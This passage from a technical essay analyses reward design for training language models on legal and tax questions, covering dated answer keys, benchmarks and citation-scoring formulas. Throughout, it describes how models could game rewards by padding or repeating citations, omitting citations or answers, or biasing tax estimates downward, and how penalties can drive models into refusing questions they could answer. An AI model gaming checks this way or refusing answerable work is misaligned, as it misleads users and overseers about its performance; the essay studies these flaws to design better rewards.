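The annual gift tax exclusion was $17,000 in 2023, $18,000 in 2024, and $19,000 in both 2025 and 2026. Suppose a developer still uses an answer key written in 2024. The model answers a question about a 2026 gift four times, giving $19,000 in three answers and $18,000 in one. Under this key, the $18,000 answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. GRPO then makes the outdated answer more likely and the three correct ones less likely.

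Reference answers become outdated in the same way. *Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a "legal validity" reward, in which a language model compares the output with a standard answer and scores it from 0 to 2. Despite the reward's name, the model does not check the output against official text, so an amendment to the law would not change the reward.

A dated key stores each value with the first and last day on which it applies. Each question includes the date of the event, and the program selects the record that covers it. The program then rewards an answer of $18,000 for a gift in December 2024 and $19,000 for one in January 2025. If no record covers the date, the program should leave the question out of the score instead of using the latest value. The IRS usually publishes next year's figures in the autumn, so the latest value may not take effect for some weeks.

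Fan and colleagues built an answer key that records how statutory text changed over time. Law students annotated provisions of Chinese criminal law and of criminal and civil procedure whose wording had changed significantly, covering 13 amendment versions from 2000 to 2025. Each question specifies a date, and the reward compares the answer with the wording in force at that time. The model could also search a collection of 16 statutes in which every article has a start and end date. During training, the number of searches that included a date rose from about 100 to over 250.

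A dated answer key keeps the reward correct, but it does not update the model after training. A model that memorises the 2026 exclusion may keep repeating it after the figure changes. A memorised figure earns the same reward as a looked-up one, so a developer who wants the model to look up thresholds has to reward it for giving the source and date too.

### How well recent models recall the law

Zubaer and colleagues asked 32 models to recite 200 German provisions without searching, and used ROUGE-L to score the answers against official text from February 2026. The same models wrote legal opinions on 81 exam cases, and three of the 32 graded all the opinions out of 100, including their own. Models that recited the exam provisions more accurately also received higher grades for their opinions, with a correlation of 0.92.

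Giving seven of the models the statutes helped much less than that correlation might suggest. Automatic search added at most 4.1 points, and supplying the provisions cited in the model solution added 2 to 6 points. By comparison, the 32 models' scores without search ranged from 4.81 to 76.42. Good recall may therefore be mostly a sign of wider legal knowledge, and training a model to recite statutes might raise its recall without improving its opinions much.

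Recall also depends on the age and detail of the text. On Fan and colleagues' dated task, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 63.30 out of 100 from memory and o4-mini scored 19.92. The models compared across versions did best on wording from 2021 and 2022, and worse on older and newer wording. The researchers' own model scored 96.73, but it could look up the articles. In *CLaw* (2025), another test on Chinese law, the best model reached 58.8% accuracy for whole articles. Across models, accuracy for individual paragraphs was about a third of that for whole articles, and paragraphs often contain the exceptions and amounts.

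*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. Gemini-3-Flash with extended reasoning did best, answering 60.62% of the 452 questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 59.96% correctly. In 85.20% of errors on average, the model named the right statute but gave the wrong version or none. The same Gemini system scored 92.92% when it only had to say whether a given version was in force, so it could often recognise a valid version that it could not name.

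Prior and colleagues measured how outdated knowledge affects answers. A model generated 697 questions about amended German provisions, and a lawyer and two senior law students accepted 312. For 115 questions, the answer depends on an amendment made after the tested models' training data ended. The table gives the share of answers to these questions that another language model gave full marks on each criterion. "Dated search" means the system took the date from the question and retrieved only provisions valid on that date.

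| System | Outcome | Reasoning | Version of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, memory only | 40.00% | 0.00% | 13.91% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 46.96% | 3.48% | 16.52% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, dated search | 83.48% | 49.57% | 74.78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, memory only | 24.35% | 0.00% | 5.22% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63.48% | 17.39% | 55.65% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated search | 86.96% | 51.30% | 70.43% |

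Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can reach the right outcome by luck. ChatGPT-5.1 never gave fully correct reasoning when it answered from memory. Dated search fixed most cases where a model used the wrong version of the law, but only about half of the answers then had fully correct reasoning. The memory-only figures may be somewhat too low, because the prompt told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided, and that setting provided none. Claude refused to answer 22 of the 115 questions.

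No published benchmark appears to measure how well recent models recall current thresholds like the three American ones. Prior and colleagues included changes to amounts, percentages and deadlines among their amendments, but they give no separate score for them. Their results suggest that a model without search will often give an outdated figure when a threshold has changed since its training. A figure unchanged for decades, such as the $10,000 threshold for cash reports, is probably much easier to recall than one that changes almost every year.

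## Checking tax and other financial arithmetic

A tax answer can quote every threshold correctly, add up without a slip, and still be thousands of dollars out because it put the income in the wrong category at the start. Reaching the right figure takes three stages:

1. *Classification* puts the facts into legal categories, for example by deciding whether a payment is wages, business income or a gift.
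2. *Rule selection* finds the rules for those categories, including exceptions, credits and the figures for the right year.
3. *Computation* applies the rules to the amounts.

A program can check a computation by repeating it. To check classification or rule selection, it needs an answer key written by someone who made those decisions correctly.

### A correct sum in the wrong category

An unmarried designer earns $100,000 from one company in 2026, with no other income and no business expenses, and asks a model how much federal tax she will owe. The company pays her as an independent contractor, but the model treats the money as wages. It subtracts the standard deduction of $16,100 and applies the brackets to the remaining $83,900 to get $13,170, which would be correct for an employee.

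A contractor also owes self-employment tax, which replaces the Social Security and Medicare taxes that an employer and employee would split. The rate is 15.3% on 92.35% of her profit, so she owes $100,000 × 0.9235 × 0.153, or about $14,130. The model's answer omits this tax entirely. It also overstates her income tax, because she can deduct half of the self-employment tax and up to 20% of her business income.

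| | Treated as wages | Treated as contractor income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Half of self-employment tax | none | −$7,065 |
| Standard deduction | −$16,100 | −$16,100 |
| Business income deduction | none | −$15,367 |
| Taxable income | $83,900 | $61,468 |
| Income tax | $13,170 | $8,235 |
| Self-employment tax | none | $14,130 |
| Total | $13,170 | $22,365 |

If she relies on the answer, she will set aside $9,195 too little. A check that recomputes the tax from "wages: $100,000" gives the model full marks. A check against the right-hand column catches the error, but only because someone has already classified her as a contractor. That classification depends on factors such as how much the company controls the way she works, and the company's own label does not settle it. If she is legally an employee, the income tax in the left-hand column is correct and the company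 owes payroll taxes.

### Scoring a return line by line

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that the tax software company Column Tax built from 51 invented federal returns for 2024. It divides tax filing into collecting the documents, entering the information, and calculating the return, and tests only the calculation. Each case supplies every input under its proper label, such as $50,000 in box 1 of Form W-2, the wage statement an employer issues. If someone had entered the designer's income there, the expected return would contain no self-employment tax, and a model that added it would lose marks.

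The test includes choosing which rules apply. For instance, the model has to work out whether a family qualifies for the Child Tax Credit, and the models often got such questions wrong. The expected answers come from Column Tax's own tax engine, a conventional program that applies the rules, because the IRS does not publish such a program.

The researchers compare the most important lines of the main form, Form 1040, with the expected amounts. A return counts as correct only if all of these lines match. The first results, from July 2025, covered four models that newer ones have since replaced:

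| Model | Returns fully correct | Returns correct within $5 on every line | Lines correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.35% | 51.96% | 81.22% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27.45% | 42.65% | 78.30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.98% | 41.18% | 77.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.04% | 38.24% | 77.40% |

The share of correct returns is much lower than the share of correct lines because one wrong line makes the whole return wrong. The gap would be even larger if errors were independent, since with 20 scored lines and an 81.22% chance of getting each one right, only about 1.6% of returns would be fully correct. In practice errors cluster, because a wrong amount near the top of the form carries through to the lines below. A score based on lines therefore penalizes an early mistake more than a late one, even if both cost the taxpayer the same.

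Many of the near misses came from applying the tax percentages where the IRS requires taxpayers to use a table, as it does for taxable income below $100,000. For an unmarried parent with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 applied the percentages and got $2,789. The table gives $2,792 because it lists the tax due at the midpoint for all incomes between $26,000 and $26,050. The designer's $13,170 would likewise be about $5 higher on a filed return. A strict check correctly rejects such figures for filing, but a $3 discrepancy hardly matters to someone deciding how much to save, unlike a missing self-employment tax.

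### Having the model write a tax program

A model can also write a program that calculates the tax, instead of doing the calculation itself. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, tested this on the TaxCalcBench cases in October 2026. Their system translates tax forms into Lean, a programming language that also lets users prove statements about their programs:

1. Software extracts each line or box (a *cell*) from the official form and creates an empty function for it.
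2. A language model fills in the functions by following the official instructions.
3. The system runs the program on worked returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and compares every cell with the expected value.
4. The model rewrites the functions that gave wrong values, for up to 20 rounds.
5. The researchers freeze the program and run it on the TaxCalcBench returns, which the model has not seen.

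They compared this cell-by-cell repair with writing the program in a single attempt and with ordinary debugging, in which the model revises the program without being directed to particular cells. The table gives the share of tax year 2025 returns that were fully correct.

| Model | No program | No program, web search | Program, one attempt | Program, ordinary debugging | Program, cell-by-cell repair |
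|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | not given | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | not given | not given | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

Without a program or a search tool, the best model scored 40%, not far above the 32.35% from July 2025, although the two figures cover different tax years. The four models tested both with and without a program all did better when they wrote one. Cell-by-cell repair greatly helped GPT-5.5, but ordinary debugging worked better for both Claude models and Kimi K3.

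The columns may not cover exactly the same returns. The paper gives the test size as 51 returns, but 38% and 66% correspond to 19 and 33 returns out of 50, and 95% corresponds to 38 out of 40. Most of the differences between methods are too large for this to explain.

A program can also get a perfect score despite errors in code that the returns don't test. Tax rules branch, for example when a married couple files separately, and a set of returns tests only the branches its taxpayers need. For tax year 2024, the returns used for repair covered 44.0% of the branches, and the TaxCalcBench returns covered 73.1%.

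The reference code used to check answers can also be wrong. The researchers compared Claude Opus 5.5's code with the reference code on a sample of 50 cells, formally proving the two equivalent on 43 and finding counterexamples on the other seven. Claude's code was wrong in six of those seven. In the other, the reference code gave certain widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the official instructions. A developer who used that code to compute rewards would penalise a model for following the instructions.

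None of these methods would help the designer if her income were entered as wages, because even a flawless program would calculate the tax as if she had earned wages, every time it ran.

### What a wrong answer costs

A test that states the facts in ordinary sentences comes closer to checking classification. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026; first released in August 2025) used 100 invented cases from an earlier dataset called SARA. Each case describes a household, and the model has to work out how much tax someone owes under nine sections of the US tax code. To do this, it must recognise which events matter for tax. But SARA's creators edited the statutes to remove ambiguity, so the cases do not include disputes as hard as whether someone is a contractor.

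The researchers used Prolog, a language in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and an engine derives the answer. They compared three methods:

- The model calculates the tax directly from the text of the statutes.
- The model translates both the rules and the facts into Prolog. If the program fails or runs for more than ten seconds, the system refuses to answer.
- The model translates only the facts. People have already translated the statutes, and the model also receives five similar cases with their translations.

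They then estimated the cost of relying on each system. Let *y* be the tax that the person owes and *ŷ* the system's figure. The cost of a case is:

- *ŷ* − *y*, if the system overstates the tax;
- 0.2 × (*y* − *ŷ*), if it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of *y*, whichever is larger, to reflect the IRS penalty for a substantial understatement;
- $270, if the system refuses to answer, which is the IRS's figure for what an average American spends on filing;
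- nothing in all other cases.

The average over all 100 cases is the break-even price, the least a company could charge per case if it paid for its system's mistakes.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270.00 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, translating rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
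| GPT-5, translating rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5, translating facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |

These models are from 2025, but comparing their accuracy with their cost is still useful. GPT-5 answered 76 cases correctly on its own, yet it cost more than a system that refused every case, because some of its errors were large. A few cases can dominate the average, and the $299 figure has a reported margin of $288 either way. The cheapest system also relied on people to translate the statutes, and its price excludes their work.

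Jurayj and colleagues use the price to compare systems. As a training reward, it would have a serious flaw, because overstating tax by $4,000 costs $4,000 while understating it by $4,000 costs nothing. For people who owe about $20,000, a model whose answers are $2,000 too high half the time and $2,000 too low the other half has an average cost of $1,000. If it learned to subtract $2,000 from every answer, half its answers would be exact, the rest would be $4,000 too low, and its average cost would fall to zero. The formula would put the cost of the designer's $9,195 shortfall at only $1,839, because she owed the tax itself anyway.

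### Formally verified law as a reward

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, April 2026) proposes training models to translate law into programs and rewarding them when a verifier accepts the result. The idea comes from mathematics, where a language model suggests the steps of a proof and a separate program accepts or rejects them.

The proposed formal language extends Catala, a programming language designed for statutes, by adding obligations, permissions, prohibitions and date calculations. A rule in Catala consists of a general case and its exceptions. If one exception applies, it determines the result. If two apply, the program reports a conflict, and if neither the general case nor any exception applies, it reports a gap.

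The verifier, a small program with no language model inside it, makes three kinds of check:

1. It confirms that each operation receives the right kind of object, so that a program cannot, for example, add a date to a sum of money.
2. It looks for inputs that produce a conflict or no result.
3. It tests general constraints, such as "the tax owed is never negative", by asking a solver to find an input that breaks them. The solver either proves that no such input exists or returns one.

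For GRPO, the model would write a group of candidate programs for the same legal text. A program would score 1 if it passes the type check and a suite of worked examples, partial credit (say 0.5) if it passes only the type check, and 0 if it fails the type check. Four programs might score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. Their advantages would then be +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51, so training would favour the two that passed everything.

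If one of those two programs treated all pay as wages and omitted self-employment tax, it would still pass the type check, never produce a negative tax, and give the right result in every worked example that involves an employee. It would receive the same +0.90 as the correct program unless the examples included a contractor.

Heydari and Leowald call this problem the specification gap. They accept that a verifier will confirm a wrong conclusion if the program encodes the wrong rule. They would narrow the gap with examples from legal commentaries, automatically generated test inputs, and expert review of the code alongside the statute. Generated inputs can reach untested branches of the code, but someone still has to supply the right answer for each input. The proposal's claim that the reward is "non-gameable in the relevant sense" therefore applies only to what the verifier and the examples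 test.

The proposed method can check less where the law calls for judgement. In an example about Congress's power to regulate commerce, the verifier requires the analysis to address all five factors that courts consider, but the language model decides whether each one supports the regulation. A similar check on the designer's case could require the answer to discuss the company's control over her work. It could not verify whether the conclusion was right, so an answer that addressed every factor thoughtlessly would pass.

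The paper reports no training result and states that the system has not yet been benchmarked. It cites a study in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. A computer can read syntactically valid code, but the code may still misstate the law.

### Models trained on computed answers

In *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models to calculate compensation in Chinese claims over dismissals, workplace injuries and traffic accidents, mainly rewarding correct final answers. They used GPT-4o to extract questions and answers from court documents, and reviewers with legal training checked some of them. Every question had to contain all the information needed for the calculation, so the models did not have to work out what had happened.

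The resulting model, LexPam, has only 1.5 billion parameters and was trained in two rounds of GRPO. In the first round, an answer earned 1 for the exact sum and 0.1 for the right format. The second round used harder questions that a larger model had failed to answer, and added a reward of up to 0.1 for legal keywords. For a traffic accident, these cover liability, insurance and the compensation calculation. The keyword reward depends only on the share of listed terms that appear in the answer, so a sentence that gets the insurance rules wrong can earn as much as one that gets them right.

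Accuracy rose from 18.78% before training to 60.65% afterwards. A separate comparison on the same training questions tested the effect of rewarding keywords, which is a crude way to reward procedure. The model reached 50.75% accuracy when the reward covered only the sum and the format, and 57.36% when it also covered keywords. Mentioning liability and insurance may have prompted the model to include them in the calculation.

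The small weight on keywords gives less protection than it seems to. The researchers sampled four answers to each question. If all four reach the wrong sum in the right format, but one contains all three traffic keywords and the others contain only two, that one gets a reward of 0.2 and the others get about 0.167. GRPO then treats this small gap as if one answer had been right and three wrong, as it did with the ruling missing from CourtListener. On questions too hard for the model, it would learn only from the keywords.

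Besides checking the final sum, Zhang and colleagues had four law students rate answers to 40 traffic questions for completeness, coverage and conciseness. LexPam averaged 4.70 out of 5, ahead of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, at 4.33. But "completeness" meant that the answer included liability, insurance and compensation, which is almost what the keyword reward had measured. The students did not rate whether the legal reasoning was correct, nor did they see answers from the model before training. LexPam scored 4.69 for completeness but got the sum right on only 47.47% of the traffic test questions, so an answer could look complete and still give the wrong amount.

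*Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on financial questions with fixed answers. The model first learned to imitate worked solutions and was then trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO). It received a reward of 1 for the right format and another 1 if a second language model judged that its answer matched the reference. This judge can accept "$46.18 billion" when the reference answer is 46184055450.1, which exact matching would reject. The model's average score on five financial benchmarks rose from 65.6 to 75.2.

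The gains were uneven. On Ant_Finance, a set of questions from the payments company Alipay, the score fell from 85.0 for the original model to 81.0 for the finished one. A version trained by GRPO alone, without the worked solutions, scored 72.2 and often produced incoherent text. When asked for a company's price-earnings ratio, it inserted the words "apple banana" into a string of financial terms. The researchers attribute such outputs to the pursuit of reward, but this answer was also wrong, so it would have earned nothing for accuracy. A version trained only on worked solutions correctly calculated a ratio of 10 but gave 100 as its final answer, so a reward for the final answer would give no credit for its reasoning.

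One of the five benchmarks, Finance-Instruct-500K, includes questions without a single fixed answer. GRPO alone raised the score there from 49.0 to 57.6, and the full training raised it to 62.9. This suggests that training on questions with fixed answers can help with other financial questions. However, the score is the share of answers that a language model judged correct, and does not measure whether advice suits a client.

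An example from the researchers shows the difference. A client with 500,000 yuan asks whether to choose a three-year deposit at 3.5% or a government bond at 4%. The model correctly calculates that the deposit would grow to 554,358.94 yuan and the bond would return 560,000 yuan in total, compares the tax on each, and recommends the bond. The reference answer is only that he should choose the bond, so a judge comparing the two answers would not lower the model's score for failing to ask whether he might need the money within three years.

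## Turning checks into a reward score

A citation check returns one verdict per citation, but GRPO uses a single number for the whole answer. The developer chooses the formula that combines the verdicts, and different formulas can train a model to behave differently, even with the same verdicts.

### Scoring one answer several ways

Suppose an answer to the Illinois woman's question cites three cases. *Ricks* is genuine and relevant. *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, 401 U.S. 424 (1971), is genuine but deals with hiring requirements, not deadlines. The third case does not exist. A developer could score the answer in several ways:

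- *Instance share* is the number of genuine citations divided by the number of all citations, counting every repeat.
- *Distinct share* is the same fraction, but counts each authority once.
- A *count with penalties* gives 1 point for each distinct genuine citation and takes away *k* points for each false one.
- A *gate* gives 1 if every citation is genuine and 0 otherwise.
- *Agreement with a reference list* compares the citations with the authorities an expert would cite. Precision is the share of cited authorities that are on the list, and recall is the share of listed authorities that the answer cites. F1 combines them: 2 × matches / (authorities cited + authorities listed).

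The table shows scores for this answer and three variations. The penalty *k* is 3, and the reference list contains *Ricks* and *Chardon v. Fernandez*, 454 U.S. 6 (1981), which applied *Ricks* to employees who received notice before their jobs ended.

| Formula | Original answer | *Ricks* cited nine more times | Nine real but irrelevant cases added | *Ricks* alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance share | 2/3 | 11/12 | 11/12 | 1 |
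| Distinct share | 2/3 | 2/3 | 11/12 | 1 |
| Count with penalties | −1 | −1 | 8 | 1 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

Repeating *Ricks* raises the instance share from 2/3 to 11/12 without removing the invented case. In general, if an answer has *a* genuine and *b* false citations, repeating a genuine one *n* more times brings the share to (*a* + *n*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*), which approaches 1 as *n* grows. Hu and colleagues used the instance share as a reward, so repetition increased their model's reward.

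Counting distinct citations removes the incentive to repeat them, provided the program treats "*Ricks*" and the full citation as the same case. It does not prevent other *padding*, which is true or permitted but useless text that a model adds to raise its score. Nine irrelevant cases raise the distinct share just as much as nine repeats raise the instance share.

Both shares also discourage useful additions to careful answers and encourage guesses in careless ones. Adding a citation that has probability *q* of being genuine changes the expected score from *a* / (*a* + *b*) to (*a* + *q*) / (*a* + *b* + 1), which is an increase only if *q* is greater than the current share. If an answer has two genuine citations and no false ones, adding a third that is 95% likely to be genuine lowers its expected score. If only one of an answer's three citations is genuine, adding a fourth that is 40% likely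 to be genuine raises it.

A count with penalties scores each citation the same way, whatever else the answer contains. But the total has no upper limit, so enough safe citations can outweigh any false one. A developer can limit this effect by capping the number of citations that earn points.

Padding an answer with extra citations can't raise its score under the gate, but each one adds a risk of failing. At GPT-5.1's error rate of 6.57%, an answer with five citations would pass about 71% of the time and one with ten about 51%, if the errors are independent. Gaps in the database lower the pass rate further. If it lacks 10% of genuine authorities, five genuine citations would all pass only 59% of the time. The gate also gives no partial credit, so if every answer in a group contains a false citation, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

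Only the check against the reference list lowers the answer's score for citing *Griggs*. The list takes expert time to compile, though, and may omit authorities that would serve just as well. Recall alone also doesn't penalize irrelevant additions. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, gave four models questions from Taiwan's bar examination and counted a hit if the response named the governing provision anywhere. For every model, most hits also named other provisions. F1 would lower the score for those additions.

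Developers can combine formulas into one reward. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) describes a reward with three parts. An answer earns up to 1 point for its format. If it passes that check, it earns up to 0.5 points for citing only laws that the prompt supplied. If it passes both checks, it also earns its F1 score against the correct sections. An answer that cites an invented section therefore earns nothing for its other citations, and the F1 score distinguishes among answers that pass both checks.

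### Answers that cite nothing

If an answer has no citations, the share is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The answer still passes a simple gate, since it contains no false citation. The developer has to decide what reward such an answer should get.

Hu and colleagues gave a score of 0 to an answer that cites nothing. Suppose a model trained this way gets a question on which no court has ruled. Three of its four answers say so and cite nothing, and the fourth cites a real case, *Griggs*. The fourth scores 1 and gets an advantage of +1.73, while the three honest answers get −0.58 each. An invented case would also have scored 0, so the model is not penalized for inventing one instead of citing nothing.

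Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make the same point about tests in general in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They prove that if a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, saying "I don't know" is never the best choice, however unsure the test-taker is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* in May 2026. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

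If omitting citations is instead scored as neutral, a model can avoid the check by leaving them out. Liao's experiment suggests how easily this could happen. The models usually cited articles without being asked. Liao then added a sentence to the prompt saying that a model unsure of the exact article number could reason without naming one. In three of the four models, the share of civil-law responses with an article citation fell from between 71% and 90% to about 5%, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. In the fourth, Qwen3.6-Flash, the share fell from 96.4% to 57.3% and accuracy fell by 2.3 points.

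Liao changed only the prompt and did no training. But these models answered about as well without citations, so training them with a reward for correct answers would do little to preserve the citations. Without citations, the client would have no authority to look up.

With a reference list, the developer can distinguish questions that need an authority from those that have none. An answer that cites nothing gets an F1 score of 0 if the list contains authorities. If the list is empty, F1 is undefined for that answer, and the developer can set it to 1.

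A model can also omit the answer itself. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, rewarded a model for the number of citations, legal terms and words it wrote, but gave no reward for a final answer. The share of responses with a properly formatted yes or no fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Most responses had grown to the length limit, which may have cut off answers the model would otherwise have given.

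### How sure a model should be before citing

Suppose that a right citation earns 1, a wrong one costs *k*, and silence earns 0. If the model's citation has probability *q* of being right, its expected score is *q* − *k*(1 − *q*). Citing beats silence when this is greater than 0, which means

*q* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

Kalai and colleagues use the same rule in reverse. They propose that a test state a confidence threshold *t* in its instructions and deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above *t*.

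Gaps in the database's coverage raise the threshold. If the database lacks a share *g* of genuine authorities, a citation passes with probability *q*(1 − *g*), and this must exceed *k* / (1 + *k*). The last column shows the effect of a 10% gap.

| Penalty *k* | Confidence needed to cite | With a 10% coverage gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
| 3 | 75% | 83% |
| 9 | 90% | never worth citing |
| 19 | 95% | never worth citing |

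With a penalty of 9, even a citation that is certainly genuine earns no net reward on average. A high penalty therefore strengthens the incentive to cite famous cases, unless the developer closes most of the gap first.

### Whether training reaches the threshold

Telling a model about the penalty is not enough. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that wrong answers would lose them up to 100 points and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and still got more than 10% wrong.

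Training with the penalty worked better. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with no penalty gave wrong answers about 15% of the time and almost never abstained. With *k* = 1, it gave wrong answers less than 2% of the time and abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. With *k* = 20, it abstained on everything. On school competition mathematics, raising *k* from 0 to 10 cut a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised its abstentions from almost none to 34.39%.

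Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can end up refusing everything, including questions it could answer. If a model begins by answering almost every question and loses points on average, training lowers its general tendency to answer. As answers become rare, the model gets less feedback from them. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model also loses its force, so little pushes the model back towards answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart. In a live test, it took at most ten training steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop answering questions it could still solve.

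GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose three of four answers cite nothing and the fourth cites one case. If the case is genuine, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the fourth answer's advantage is +1.73. If the case is false and *k* is 9, the rewards are −9, 0, 0 and 0, and its advantage is −1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a penalty of 9 the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the model learns to cite whenever it is more than 50% sure, instead of 90%. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.75 and −6.75, which preserves the 9-to-1 ratio between penalty and reward.

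Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, left out the division and tested the threshold on school arithmetic. Their model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so answering should give a positive average reward if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.3. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model almost stopped answering. In one run with a penalty of about 3, also above that threshold, it kept answering, perhaps because its accuracy improved during training. The experiment roughly supports the formula, but three runs at two penalties are too few to locate the threshold precisely.

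Che and colleagues recommend that the model always answer and state its confidence *c*. Part of its reward is 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This score is highest on average when *c* equals the true probability of being right, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward. The developer applies the confidence threshold after training and can change it without retraining the model. For legal advice, a program could remove every citation below the threshold or send it to a lawyer.

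### Choosing a holding when the right one is missing

*Commit or Abstain?* measured how models handle this choice in law. It used CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 test questions taken from American court opinions. Each question shows a passage that cites a case, with the case's holding removed, and the model chooses the holding from five options. The study added a sixth option, "none of the holdings fits", to every question. In 1,670 randomly chosen questions, it also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

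The study compared six ordinary language models with four *decision models*, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. The table shows six of these ten models. A wrong pick means choosing a holding when none is correct, and a false abstention means choosing "none" when the correct holding is among the options.

| Model | Type | Wrong picks | False abstentions |
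|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The language models were mostly cheaper products, and all were run at low reasoning settings, so stronger systems might do better. Each wrong pick misrepresents an authority, and a check that only confirms the authority exists would not catch the error.

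The study scores each system by *k* × wrong citations + needless reviews, where a needless review is a question sent to a person although the correct holding was available. If either the best option is right or none is, the expected penalty is *k*(1 − *q*) for citing and *q* for abstaining. Citing therefore has the lower expected penalty when *q* > *k* / (1 + *k*), the same threshold as before.

On its own, Gemini cited a wrong holding on 18.4% of questions and caused needless reviews on 3.0%. When the system accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell to 9.4% and needless reviews rose to 12.7%. If a wrong citation is *k* times as bad as a needless review, the total penalty per 100 questions is 18.4*k* + 3.0 without the second model and 9.4*k* + 12.7 with it, so the second model is worth using once *k* exceeds about 1.1. The study found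 no empirical estimate of *k* for legal research, but sanctions for a false citation are surely worse than an extra lookup.

Training for accuracy can work against this score. The study trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 10,000 questions with correct answers, some of which were "none". Its accuracy rose from 43.6% to 74.9%, mostly because it abstained far less often when the correct holding was among the options. But on questions with no correct holding, it picked a wrong one 38.1% of the time, up from 21.8%. Across all the questions, these figures imply that wrong citations rose from about 17% to 20% while needless reviews fell from about 40% to 5%. By the study's own score, the untrained model is better if a wrong citation is penalized more than about ten times as heavily as a needless review.

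## How a reward for the checked parts changes the unchecked parts

A citation score depends only on the citations, but training on it also changes the rest of the advice. Whether that advice gets better or worse depends mainly on whether, among the answers the model already writes, those with higher citation scores also tend to give better advice.

### One score for every sentence

Suppose a model writes four answers to the Illinois woman's question. An answer scores 1 if all its citations are real and 0 otherwise. An employment lawyer rates the advice from 0 to 1, ignoring the citations, and these ratings do not affect the training.

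| Answer | Citation score | Advice quality | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites *Ricks* and says she has 60 days left | 1 | 0.4 | +1 |
| Cites *Ricks* and warns that the meeting may count as notice | 1 | 0.6 | +1 |
| Asks what the manager said and explains both outcomes, but cites an invented case | 0 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Explains both outcomes without asking, and cites an invented case | 0 | 0.7 | −1 |

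In the version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the hasty claim about 60 days as strongly as the citation of *Ricks*. It also suppresses the question about the manager along with the invented case. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls this problem "reward aliasing" and links it to noisier training.

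Rewarding correct citations has a lasting effect on the advice only if the quality of the advice is correlated with the citation score. If the question about the manager appeared equally often in answers that pass the check and answers that fail it, the updates making the question more or less likely would be noise and would roughly cancel over many groups.

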